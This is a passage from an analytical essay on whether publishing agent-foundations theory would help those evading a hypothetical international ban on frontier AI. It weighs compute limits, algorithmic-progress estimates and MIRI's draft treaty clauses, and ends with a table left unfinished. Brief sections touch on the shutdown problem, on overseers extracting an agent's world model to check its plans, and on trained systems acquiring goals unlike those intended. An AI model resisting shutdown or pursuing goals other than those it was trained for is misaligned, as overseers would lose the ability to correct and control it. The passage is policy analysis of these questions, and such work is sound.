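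Garrabrant and his co-authors also give an algorithm that meets the criterion. On day n, it takes a growing list of all possible quick trading programs, gives each one a limited budget and combines them into a super-trader. It then searches possible lists of prices until it finds one at which the super-trader can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars that day, whatever turns out to be true. These daily gains add up to less than a dollar, so neither the super-trader nor any of the traders in it ever exploits the market.

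This algorithm is far too slow to use. To test one list of prices, it has to check which combinations of true and false are possible for the sentences involved. A hundred sentences allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They give no running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices.

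A cleverer program would not remove every difficulty. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can say, for every provable sentence, how long a logical inductor will take to become confident in it. Such a formula would solve problems that no computer can solve. Someone might still find a fast approximation that works well on ordinary problems, but the approximation would supply only beliefs, and a builder would still need a way to choose actions. The comparison of beliefs to market prices, perhaps the easiest part to reuse, was also in print before 2016.

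AIXI and logical induction are both precisely defined, but nobody can use either definition directly. People could turn AIXI into a program because practical substitutes for its methods of prediction and planning already existed, while logical induction had no such substitutes when MIRI released it. To judge whether a definition is safe to publish, a theorist would therefore have to consider the algorithms other people have or may invent later, as well as the definition itself.

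### From Solomonoff to DeepMind

AIXI's predictor extends an idea that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it and giving more weight to the short ones. It does as well as any computable predictor, apart from a constant amount of error, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weighting to define machine intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They score an agent π as

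Υ(π) = Σ_{μ} 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ ranges over all computable environments, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ, and V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect there. An agent is intelligent, on this definition, if it does well across many environments, and simple environments count most. Some readers reject that preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments, but finds no justification for the appeal to Occam's razor.

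Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Hutter later became a senior researcher there. Writing from DeepMind, Legg and Veness (2011) traced the work in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* back through AIXI to Solomonoff. They thought that without a more precise definition of intelligence, people trying to build generally intelligent machines would have no reliable way to measure progress. So there is good evidence that this theory influenced at least one founder of a leading AI company.

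The evidence that the theory shaped DeepMind's methods is much weaker. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, looks a little like the AIXI approximation because it combines tree search with learned judgment. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, had also been one of Veness's co-authors. But Veness and colleagues had borrowed this kind of search from computer Go, where programmers were already using it, and they expected to borrow more from Go programs later. Language models also resemble Solomonoff induction, since they learn by predicting what comes next in a sequence. But Claude Shannon had studied how well people predict the next letter of English text by 1951, before Solomonoff's work appeared.

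A theory can persuade talented people that a general agent is a well-defined thing they might try to build, even if they never use the theory's mathematics. This may have been the most important effect of Legg and Hutter's work, but it would be very hard to measure, because nobody knows what Legg would have done without that work or whether DeepMind would have been much different.

### What a capable agent has to contain

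A more recent theorem bears more directly on design. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must learn a world model, a system that predicts the effects of actions. Some engineers build agents that learn a world model and plan with it. Others, in the spirit of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model, have hoped to do without one.

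Richens and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, consider an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see which state it is in, it can get from any state to any other, and the odds that govern the environment never change. Its goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that, for every goal, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. Then its behaviour alone is enough to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate P̂ satisfies

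|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is one half and δ is 0.1, the estimate for an agent that can handle 11 sub-goals could be off by as much as 0.24. For an agent that can handle 101, the maximum error falls to about 0.07. Even an unreliable agent must have learned an accurate model if it can handle goals with enough sub-goals.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an inspector wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. She gives the agent a goal that it can meet by betting either that the door will open at most k times in n pulls or that it will open more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one bet. She repeats this with different values of k, and the value at which the agent changes its bet indicates the probability. She needs no access to the agent's internal workings.

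This does not work for an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly without a world model, and that no one can work out the odds from its behaviour.

They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and their error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n for goals of length n.

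Builders and overseers could both use this result. Builders learn that they should stop looking for ways to avoid world models, and Richens and colleagues say that it favours designs with an explicit one. A group that could query somebody else's capable agent might also extract what the agent knows about its environment and use that to plan for the group's own goals. For overseers, many proposals for checking an agent's plans require an accurate world model, which they may not know how to build. The theorem suggests that they could get one from the agent itself, and that the model would improve as the agent became better at long tasks.

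For now, the theorem probably helps builders more than overseers. Builders can act on its general lesson immediately, but overseers need a way to extract an agent's world model that works outside tiny environments. A world with 20 states and 5 actions has at most 2,000 transition probabilities to estimate, while nobody could list the states of a city. The theorem also shows only that the agent's behaviour contains this information, not whether the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the assumptions, extending the result to agents that cannot see everything.

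Alignment theory contributed a little to the theorem. Richens and colleagues criticize a 1970 result, the good regulator theorem, which was supposed to show that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. They point out that a "model" in the 1970 sense could be an agent that does the same thing in every situation, and they refer readers to a 2021 discussion by the alignment theorist John Wentworth.

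### A method that cites the theorem

A year later, Alibaba's Qwen Team cited the theorem in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) as a reason to train world models for AI agents. The team thought research on language-model agents had focused almost entirely on choosing actions and neglected predicting their results. It trained language models to predict what an environment would return after each action, such as the text a computer terminal would display after a command or the next screen of a phone app. The training used more than ten million records of interactions in seven kinds of environment.

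The team used the trained models in two ways. First, the models stood in for real environments while a separate agent practised. An agent that practised searching in invented worlds with invented web pages raised its score on a real information-gathering test from 34.0 to 50.3, while one that trained with a live search engine reached 45.6. Second, the team trained a model to predict environments before training it as an agent, and reported improvements across seven benchmarks.

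So the Qwen Team cites a theoretical result about agents as one reason for a method that makes agents better, but it is much less clear that the method depended on the result. The team also cites Yann LeCun, Danijar Hafner and others for the view that an agent has to predict the world to act well in it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that this idea has a long history in AI and control, and attributes its recent popularity to progress in video prediction, robotics and language models, among other things. A team that had never seen the theorem could easily have built the same system.

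The theorem also leaves out most of what the Qwen Team had to find out by experiment. Under the theorem, a capable agent will contain a world model, but it doesn't follow that training one separately will help. In one experiment, an agent's score on a test called Tool Decathlon fell from 32.4 to 31.5 after it practised using software tools in a plain simulation. The score rose to 36.1 only after the team gave the simulator detailed instructions, for example to return errors or hold back part of an answer.

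At most, the theorem drew more attention to an approach that was already popular. Informal arguments could also encourage people to build agents. Some alignment researchers believe that a system must be a capable agent to carry out ambitious tasks. If they argue this well, they may persuade developers to build more capable agents. MIRI has said that machine-learning scientists began to take AI risk seriously only after the people warning about it had clarified their concepts enough to stop talking nonsense. If clearer concepts helped that idea spread, they could also help spread ideas about building agents.

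Still, developers pay more attention to a successful experiment than to an abstract argument. When thousands of people are trying out ideas, somebody will probably test any plausible one within months, whether or not a theorist has written about it. So while the field is crowded and open, the attention a theorist draws to an idea probably matters little. It would matter more under a ban, because far fewer people would be running experiments and a neglected idea might stay neglected for years.

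### Training on human feedback

People who argue that alignment research speeds up AI often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model like GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learns to continue text, and the most likely continuation of a question is not always a helpful answer. OpenAI collected examples of good responses, had people rank the model's outputs, and used those preferences as a reward signal to train the model further. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which calls the resulting models InstructGPT, presents this as work on alignment, meaning that it trains models to act as their users intend.

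People generally rated a much smaller InstructGPT model above the GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, according to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023). The smaller model had the same architecture as GPT-3 and, apart from size, differed only in its extra training on human data. So in users' ratings, a method developed partly for safety more than made up for a large difference in size. OpenAI later used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in 2022.

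This shows that fixing an alignment problem can make a system far more useful, even if the system knows little more than it did before. But researchers fixed this one by collecting data, training models and comparing the results. They did not need a theory of agency, so the case gives little evidence about whether theorems would have a similar effect.

GPT-3's faults showed up in everyday use, and people could easily rate whether a change had helped. Many of the faults that agent-foundations researchers study do not show up in this way. For example, an agent that acts on proofs about itself might take $5 instead of $10 because it has found a misleading one. Today's commercial agents do not act on such proofs, so repairing that fault would not make them any more useful.

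A solution to the shutdown problem, meaning a reliable way to make an agent accept being switched off, might weaken a ban even if it didn't make agents any more intelligent. Some governments may comply with a ban partly because they are afraid of losing control of an agent they build. If a theorist published a solution, those governments would have less to fear and might be more tempted to build an agent. The solution would also make any agent that used it less dangerous, so whether publication would be harmful overall depends on how many more people would try to build one.

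### Building without a theory

Developers built today's leading AI systems without starting from a theory of agency. They trained large neural networks on huge amounts of data, kept what worked and repeated the process with more computing power. If this process can produce general agents, a builder doesn't need the theory, and publishing it would seem to help builders little.

MIRI accepts much of this argument. In 2018 it wrote that humanity does not need coherent concepts of optimization to reach AGI, because hill-climbing (making many changes and keeping the ones that help) can get there. Human intelligence evolved this way, without a theory to guide the process. But evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people came to want other things and use birth control. MIRI meant this as a warning that developers who relied on huge amounts of gradient descent could likewise end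 up with a capable system whose goals differed from the ones they had trained it for.

The theorem about world models supports the same view. If an agent must learn a world model to do well at a range of long tasks, developers who train it on such tasks will get a world model whether or not they planned to. The proof requires the agent to succeed at only n fairly simple goals, each a choice between two outcomes. Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain why large models sometimes have abilities nobody trained them for.

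The record so far supports the view that theory adds little. The most direct attempt to build an agent from a theory of ideal agency produced a program that could play tic-tac-toe and make a fair attempt at Pacman, while engineers who scaled up neural networks produced systems that can write software and search the web.

But the evolution argument shows only that a theory is unnecessary, given enough trials. It doesn't show how many trials a good theory would save, and evolution needed an enormous number. MIRI also gives the example of Archimedes, who could do useful work in integral and differential calculus long before anyone had formalized either. Fields like these grew quickly only after someone had put the ideas in a form that many people could learn and use. The theory was still very useful, even though practice came first in that case too.

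The record also comes from a period when developers who got stuck could usually buy more chips, so they had little reason to spend years looking for a theory that would let them use fewer. A ban on large computing clusters would take that easier option away.

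## What theory would be worth to someone breaking a ban

A violator that can't buy more chips has to get more out of the ones it has. Whether theory would help with that depends on the violator. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes three kinds. A state might run a secret project with hidden data centres and good security. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek might break the rules, although these companies generally obey the law and the authorities know who they are. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources might carry on because they believe in the work.

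### What each violator lacks

A state breaking a ban would probably find published theory useful, but a lack of it is unlikely to stop the state. It can pay mathematicians for decades, so in time it might prove for itself whatever theorists elsewhere withhold. Computing power is a harder problem, because a project that has to stay hidden can't build the largest data centres. Any method that gets more from the same chips would therefore be valuable. A secret project can also employ only people it trusts, and they can't discuss their work at conferences. Published theory would give them ideas from researchers outside the project without having to share anything in return.

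Established developers already have the people, code, data and trained models. During a ban they would lack permission to use them, which theory can't provide. But theory could still help them improve the models they are allowed to train. MIRI's draft treaty would let a company train models with up to 10²⁴ operations, as long as the authorities approve and monitor the larger runs. A company that adopted every new published idea could make its approved models better each year at the same size. One of them might eventually become the kind of system the ban is meant to prevent, even if nobody at the company intended to break the ban. Scher argues that chip limits alone would not be enough because algorithms and data would keep improving.

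Rogue academics lack both chips and engineers. Scher expects that if they progress at all, they will do so slowly, with contributions from many individuals, or through a new paradigm, meaning a way of building AI other than training large neural networks. Theory matters in both cases. Open publication lets scattered people who can't share a laboratory build on each other's work. A new paradigm has to start from some idea about how an intelligent system could work, and agent foundations has many. Rogue academics are therefore the violators most likely to need more theory, but they are probably also the least likely to succeed. Even MIRI, with millions of dollars and a full-time staff, largely failed in its search for an alternative to gradient descent.

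### Why a ban could make theory more valuable

Builders can improve an AI system by using more computation or by using it more efficiently. A ban caps the amount of computation, so people who want to keep going will put more effort into efficiency. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, expects that researchers short of chips would run smaller experiments and give up sooner on unpromising ones. He also thinks it plausible that strict limits would push them toward ideas that take less computation to develop and that suit systems trained with less computation.

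A violator who can't train a large network also has good reason to spend years on a different paradigm that might need far less computing power. Nobody knows whether general agents can be built with so much less, but under a ban that would be the only route open to most violators.

A ban that works also gives ideas time to mature. In 2018, MIRI took comfort from the possibility that AGI was near, but that comfort wouldn't apply under such a ban. Solomonoff's theory of prediction dates from 1964, and the Pacman program that drew on it appeared 45 years later. A theory that takes that long to become a method is harmless if AGI arrives in five years, but it may not be if a ban holds for fifty. Scher and colleagues say the halt they propose could last decades.

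All this assumes that somebody can turn the theory into a working system during those years. That normally takes experiments, so their size matters.

### How many chips it takes to test an idea

Barnett, who works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, listed 36 innovations that developers used to train two prominent open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original publication to estimate how many operations the experiments took in total and how much hardware the researchers had. He then asked how many of the innovations could still have been developed under various limits on computing.

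About half of the 36 innovations needed less hardware than eight H100 chips, or fewer operations than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents where they are. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, is among the innovations that needed little computing power. Its inventors trained their models on one machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, but several of these needed a lot of hardware to test.

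Barnett concludes that limits on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow the improvement of algorithms dramatically. The hardware evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the original papers gave hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. The other 13 include nine of the eleven that used the most computation (more than 6×10²² operations). However, the operation counts cover all 36 and give roughly the same result.

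Publications also rarely mention failed experiments, so finding these ideas took more computation than Barnett's figures show. He counted only the work that introduced each idea, and later researchers often used much more computation to check that it held up in large models. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips could have managed with less computation. Among innovations whose experiments took a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would reach 10²⁴ operations, and the median hardware would be about 1,000 H100s. But researchers tend to use whatever they have, so the growth may partly reflect bigger budgets rather than harder problems.

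The 36 innovations in Barnett's study are things like better ways to spread training over many chips or to break text into pieces, and none is a theorem about agents. The study is good evidence that people can find useful engineering ideas with little compute, but only indirect evidence about agent foundations.

### Ideas that only pay off at scale

Scher reports that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. Small experiments can also understate how useful an idea is at scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed well-known improvements one at a time to see how much more computation the models then needed. Most of the improvements cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them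 together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

The researchers then compared transformers with LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimate that an LSTM would need 352 times as much computation as even an early transformer. They also estimate that the switch to transformers and a better rule for dividing computation between larger models and more data together account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long and sensitive to how well their LSTMs would have scaled.

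If the study's estimates are right, a violator with very little computing power gets much less from a published improvement than a large company does. At 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of new algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain. This would hurt the rogue academic badly. It would hurt a covert state less, because a state that could train with 10²⁴ operations would be well above the study's 2023 budgets and would get the full benefit of published methods.

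Gundlach and colleagues also argue that limits on computing power make such improvements harder to discover, because a transformative idea can look modest at small scale. The rule for dividing computation is an example. Developers had an influential version by 2020, but it was wrong, partly because the researchers who derived it had used small models. Researchers published a corrected version in 2022, after experiments that Barnett estimates took about 10²³ operations. A violator without enough computing power for such experiments might follow the wrong rule for years.

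The transformer is a partial counterexample. It is the most scale-dependent improvement in the study, yet its inventors found it with eight modest chips, because it was already somewhat better at that scale and they did not need to know how much better it would become. Someone working under a ban could likewise notice a promising idea but would struggle to learn whether it justified a large and risky training run.

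A theory that could predict which ideas will scale would remove some of the need for large experiments, and it would be worth most to people who can't run them. That need makes a theory less useful if it still has to be tested at scale, but more useful if it can replace the testing. Agent-foundations researchers mostly work on other questions, and it is unclear whether anything they find would help predict what scales.

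### How fast algorithms improve

The value of one idea to a violator depends partly on how quickly they would have progressed without it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted an equation that separates the effect of better algorithms from the effect of larger models and more data. It found that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is usually rounded to a threefold improvement each year.

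Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer contributed a factor of 7.2 (range 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress. Their estimate barely changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10²² operations to 7.2 at 10²⁵. This is hard to reconcile with Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 352. Part of the reason may be that early models were rarely large, so the historical data provide little evidence of how an old design would perform at modern scale. Ho and colleagues warn that some recent innovations may bring little or no benefit in much smaller models.

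Two analyses from December 2025 suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and estimates that the computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The estimate rests on three families of Llama models, whose individual estimates range from almost no improvement to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes improvements made after the main training run. It estimates a 16-fold or 60-fold fall a year, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

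The higher figures measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly it comes to take fewer resources to match an existing system. Some of the measured gain may not be real, because developers increasingly train models to do well on the tests. Catch-up progress would help a violator who wants to copy the best system from before the ban. The lower estimates may be a better guide if the violator wants to build the first superintelligence, because there would be no existing system to match.

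### What one insight would be worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a violator can manage a training run of 10²⁴ operations, and a prohibited system would need 10²⁶ with the methods known when the ban begins. The violator would have a hundredth of the computation needed. The real gap could be much larger or smaller. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges fundamental uncertainty about how much computation a dangerous system would take.

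If methods improve by a factor r each year, a gap of G closes in

T = ln G / ln r

years. A single insight that cuts the computation needed by a factor u saves ln u / ln r of those years. With G = 100 and u = 10, the results are:

| Yearly improvement | Years to close the gap | Years the insight saves |
|---|---|---|
| 20× (expected catch-up rate for 2026) | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 6× (first of the December 2025 estimates) | 2.6 | 1.3 |
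| 3× (2012 to 2023) | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 1.1× (assumed rate under a strict ban) | 48 | 24 |

So an insight that would have brought a violator about two years closer if research were still open brings it 24 years closer under a ban that has nearly stopped progress. The insight is worth more under the ban because the violator has few other ways to advance.

Smaller results become more valuable in the same proportion. Gundlach and colleagues found that most innovations saved less than a factor of 1.5. A result that saves that much is worth about four months of progress when methods improve threefold a year, and more than four years when they improve by a tenth a year.

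The assumed rate of 1.1 has some basis, though it is far from certain. Scher informally guesses that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because people would fear prison or stigma and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced. If progress on a logarithmic scale is proportional to effort, keeping 10% of the effort would turn a threefold yearly improvement into about a 1.12-fold one.

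But research effort usually has diminishing returns. Many people in a crowded field work on the same problem, so losing nine-tenths of them may slow progress by less than nine-tenths. If progress instead followed the square root of effort, methods would improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and the insight would save under seven years rather than 24.

Better hardware would have a similar effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computation per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. If chips kept improving at that rate and violators could get them, the combined improvement would be about 1.43-fold a year, and the insight would save a little over six years. A single idea would save violators decades only if the ban held back both chips and other ideas.

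The figure of 24 years also depends on the violator never finding the insight alone. In this simple model, even a violator that has the insight from the start needs 24 years of ordinary progress to cover the rest of the gap. If it would have found the insight itself within those 24 years, publication does not change when it finishes. If it would have taken until year 30, publication saves it six years. In practice an early insight would probably lead to others, so the model understates the harm of early publication. Still, withholding a result for a few years achieves little if violators are likely to find it well before they could use it.

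A tenfold insight is also a lot to expect from a theorem. It would be worth more than the transformer, by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and nobody has shown that any result in agent foundations has reduced the cost of training a capable system. Some theory might help a violator in ways the model can't represent, such as by making a planner reliable enough to use. But the tenfold example mainly shows how a ban changes the value of a useful result, not that theorists often produce one.

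### Fewer people to use an idea, and fewer to rediscover it

Scher thinks tens of thousands of people is a reasonable estimate of how many are relevant to frontier AI development. If there were 30,000 and their number fell in proportion to effort, between 300 and 3,000 would remain during a ban, many of them in groups that had to hide from each other. A theorem can't do harm until somebody reads it, sees how to use it and builds something. In 2018, an engineer at any of dozens of companies might have noticed a paper's hint about better planning, but during a ban perhaps nobody would.

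A smaller field lowers the chance that a given result helps anyone. It also lowers the chance that anyone would have found the result had it not been published, so a published result that reaches a violator is more likely to be one they would otherwise have lacked. Counterfactual uplift depends on both chances. For ordinary results, which many people can use and rediscover, a smaller field may leave the uplift about the same. For the kind of idea that deconfusion aims at, which is hard to discover but easy to learn, a smaller field could raise the uplift considerably.

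The three violators also differ in their reasons for reading theory. A state determined to build a prohibited system can assign a team to read everything theorists publish. Rogue academics might read the same work because they enjoy it, and some might have written it. Engineers at a law-abiding company would have less reason to look for applications they couldn't lawfully develop.

### When AI systems do the research

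These estimates all assume that people do the research. Frontier AI companies are trying to automate the work of their own researchers and engineers, and Scher expects the balance between humans and AI systems to shift substantially within several years. He thinks AI systems will probably do a large share of AI research, and might do all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. The draft treaty aims to halt progress before anyone builds AGI that could automate this research. When Scher and colleagues wrote it in 2025, they reported that some independent experts' median forecasts for such automation ranged from 2028 to 2033. A treaty that takes years to negotiate could easily come into force after those dates.

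Scher points out that most work on new AI methods takes both human experts and computing power, but will take only computing power once AI systems are good at research. Criminal penalties would then do much less to reduce this work, because they deter human experts, and most of it would no longer require any. A covert project that could not recruit a hundred trustworthy scientists might run a hundred copies of a model instead.

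Theory would also become easier to turn into code. Today, someone who reads a theorem about planning has to understand it, guess what practical algorithm it suggests, write the program and work out why it fails. An AI system that is good at mathematics and programming could attempt this for many interpretations of the theorem at once. It took decades to get from Solomonoff's theory to a working program, and a similar step might then take months. That would weaken the argument that abstract work is safe because nobody knows how to use it.

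The same system could look for results that theorists had withheld. Easier programming raises the violator's chance of success when a result is public, and easier rediscovery raises it when the result is secret, so the difference between the two chances could grow or shrink. In the worked example, automated research that restored a threefold yearly improvement would cut the value of the insight from 24 years back to about two. It would also close the whole gap in about four years, and by then publishing theory would be a small part of the ban's problems.

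Scher says that previous studies disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research, and that the public evidence doesn't settle it. AI systems might produce thousands of ideas and have no means to test them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the opposite case, in which better software makes AI systems better at research, and they improve the software again fast enough for progress to accelerate. Limits on hardware would then no longer prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. If experiments are the bottleneck, a theory that helped AI systems choose which ideas to test would be especially useful to a violator.

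New concepts would be harder for a violator to rediscover than proofs. When a question is public and only the proof is secret, a violator can have an AI system search for a proof, and a computer can check a formal proof without any expensive experiment. Withholding proofs may therefore soon achieve very little. But no program can check that a definition is the right one to work with, and a violator who has never seen a concept may not know there is anything to look for. Agent-foundations researchers produce both proofs and concepts, and the definitions and open problems they now publish most freely may be what they would most need to keep secret.

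## How draft bans on AI research would treat theory

Whether a ban would require theorists to keep their definitions private depends first on its rules about research. MIRI has published two drafts with such rules: the treaty text that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the agreement that Scher and colleagues released that November. The two share much of their wording, but they differ on research in ways that matter a lot to people working on agent foundations.

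### Two definitions of Restricted Research

In both drafts, Restricted Research is research that officials may monitor or forbid. The book treaty's *Article VIII* restricts work that fits any of five listed kinds. The November agreement instead restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification, and then gives examples.

| Kind of research | Book treaty | November agreement |
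|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricted if they raise capabilities or efficiency at all | Restricted if they raise capabilities significantly toward superintelligence or cut computation dramatically |
| Training spread over many sites | Restricted | Restricted if it would allow ASI development outside monitored facilities or is designed to evade the limits |
| AI other than machine learning | Restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance toward ASI |
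| Better AI chips | Restricted | Restricted |
| AI for a specific use, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption | Permitted if it does not advance general capabilities |

The row on AI other than machine learning matters most for agent foundations. Under the book treaty, someone who studies a new kind of AI is doing Restricted Research even if the idea could never work. Most agent-foundations research isn't about neural networks, so an official could read this clause as covering nearly the whole field. A theorist could reply that a theorem about ideal agents is not research into any way of building AI. The treaty's definitions, in *Article II*, don't include "paradigm" or "machine learning", so they don't resolve this disagreement. They define AI so broadly that Scher and colleagues, who use the same definition, worry it might cover spellcheckers.

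Scher and colleagues extend their draft ban beyond machine learning because they think other kinds of AI would probably need far less computing power, and an agreement built around chips would fail if one of them succeeded. They also fear that banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to invent an approach outside the definition and race ahead with it.

Even so, their notes are milder, and only keep open the possibility of restricting other approaches if these seem likely to lead to ASI. The examples given are brain-inspired AI, the mapping of connections in brains, fast genetic algorithms and the hand-written symbolic programs of early AI, but not agent foundations. However, the article itself already counts research in other paradigms as restricted if it passes the general test, so it is unclear whether officials would need to make a further decision before acting against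 a theorist.

The November agreement's milder wording may leave out small gains in efficiency that add up. Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed to train a model by a third. The book treaty covers this because it is a gain in efficiency, but the November agreement may not, because it is hardly a dramatic reduction. Yet three such methods, if they can be combined, would cut the computation to less than a third of what it was, which is about as much as an average year of progress has achieved. Scher and colleagues give this steady accumulation as their first reason for restricting research at all. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, the clusters that inspectors have to watch shrink threefold too, and a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single chip within three years. In their notes, they accordingly say that the prohibition would need to cover all research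 that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, which is much closer to the book treaty than to the article the notes are meant to explain.

Scher and colleagues published the agreement in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference in July 2026. Their summary there still describes the dangerous research as work that advances toward ASI or endangers verification.

Neither version of Article VIII exempts alignment research, although Scher and colleagues clearly want it to continue. In their hypothetical timetable, the fifth of six stages directs the world's effort toward the problems blocking safe superintelligence and lists alignment research first. The agreement lets officials make exceptions for "safety evaluations", but those exceptions apply to training runs, which a theorist does not need. Article VIII explicitly encourages research on drug discovery and climate modelling,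 whereas an alignment theorist has to rely on her work not counting as a material advance toward ASI.

The bill from Sanders and Casar instead uses tests based on what a system can do and how much computation went into training it, so neither test would cover a theorem. The bill would not restrict theorists, but it would also give the government no rule for a theorem that would help someone build a prohibited system.

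### Controlled, Banned, and who decides

Once research counts as restricted, officials have to class it as either Controlled or Banned. Governments must monitor Controlled Research and make it available for review, and must prevent Banned Research. For a theorist, whether work is Controlled or Banned may matter more than whether it is restricted, because Controlled work can continue.

Neither draft gives a criterion for telling the two classes apart. Both leave the decision to a Research Controls division, to which every member state sends a representative. In the book treaty, the division belongs to a new international agency, while in the November agreement it belongs to the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement from day to day. The division interprets the categories, answers researchers' questions about them and can modify them as conditions change. A theorist unsure which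 class her work falls into could ask the division, but she might have to describe her idea to get an answer.

Under the November agreement, the head of the technical body can move the boundary of Restricted Research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. If officials learned that a new approach to planning looked dangerous, they could restrict research on it the same day, though that would be too late if the key paper was already online, and either government could let the restriction lapse a month later.

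The agreement is less clear about changes that aren't urgent. Article VIII refers to the procedure in Article III, but Article III's general power to propose new technical definitions applies to a list of articles that doesn't include Article VIII. This may just be a drafting error, but it would need fixing, since most questions about theory are unlikely to be emergencies.

Scher and colleagues leave the boundary of banned research vague partly because they do not know where it should go. When a commenter called Tsvi proposed tests for identifying AGI research, Scher replied that the team lacked good answers on the details. Scher's later paper on verification also takes no position on which research an agreement should prohibit. Officials would therefore have to decide where to draw the boundary with little guidance from these researchers.

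### Teaching and publishing

Both drafts forbid member states to assist, encourage or share Banned Research, including by teaching, publishing, funding, hosting or supervising it, or by helping people collaborate on it. A ban on these terms would control publication as well as research, but only for work that officials have classified as Banned. The clause does not apply to Controlled Research.

Treaties bind governments, so each country would have to pass its own laws to restrict researchers. Scher and colleagues say they made the list long so that a project couldn't avoid the restrictions by dividing its work between countries. They suggest that governments could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. That would probably work better on academics who depend on grants and journals than on a secret state project that doesn't need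 them.

Under this clause, a university course on logical induction might count as teaching Banned Research if officials put research on the subject in the Banned class, even though anyone could still find the 2016 paper online. Neither draft has a rule for results that were public before officials classified them. A strict reading would burden teachers and students while withholding very little from someone trying to break the ban.

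A theorist might also make a restricted discovery by accident. The book treaty's *Article IX* requires each country to set up secure arrangements for reporting and containing such discoveries, and the November agreement keeps the requirement. It applies to all Restricted Research, including work that officials might class as Controlled, so a theorist might have to keep quiet about a result she is free to study. The reports go to the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative, so a report with too much detail could give the idea to a government that is secretly building a prohibited agent. The drafts would protect sensitive information that inspectors gather, but they have no rule about how much of a discovery a report should reveal.

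Each country would also set penalties in proportion to the violation. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Publishing a theorem about agents would fall far short of that. Both drafts presume that unauthorized AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits on training, but the theorist would not have trained anything.

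### Four results under the two drafts

The examples below apply the wording to four results that don't exist yet. The classifications are only the most natural readings of that wording.

| Result | Book treaty | November agreement |
|---|---|---|
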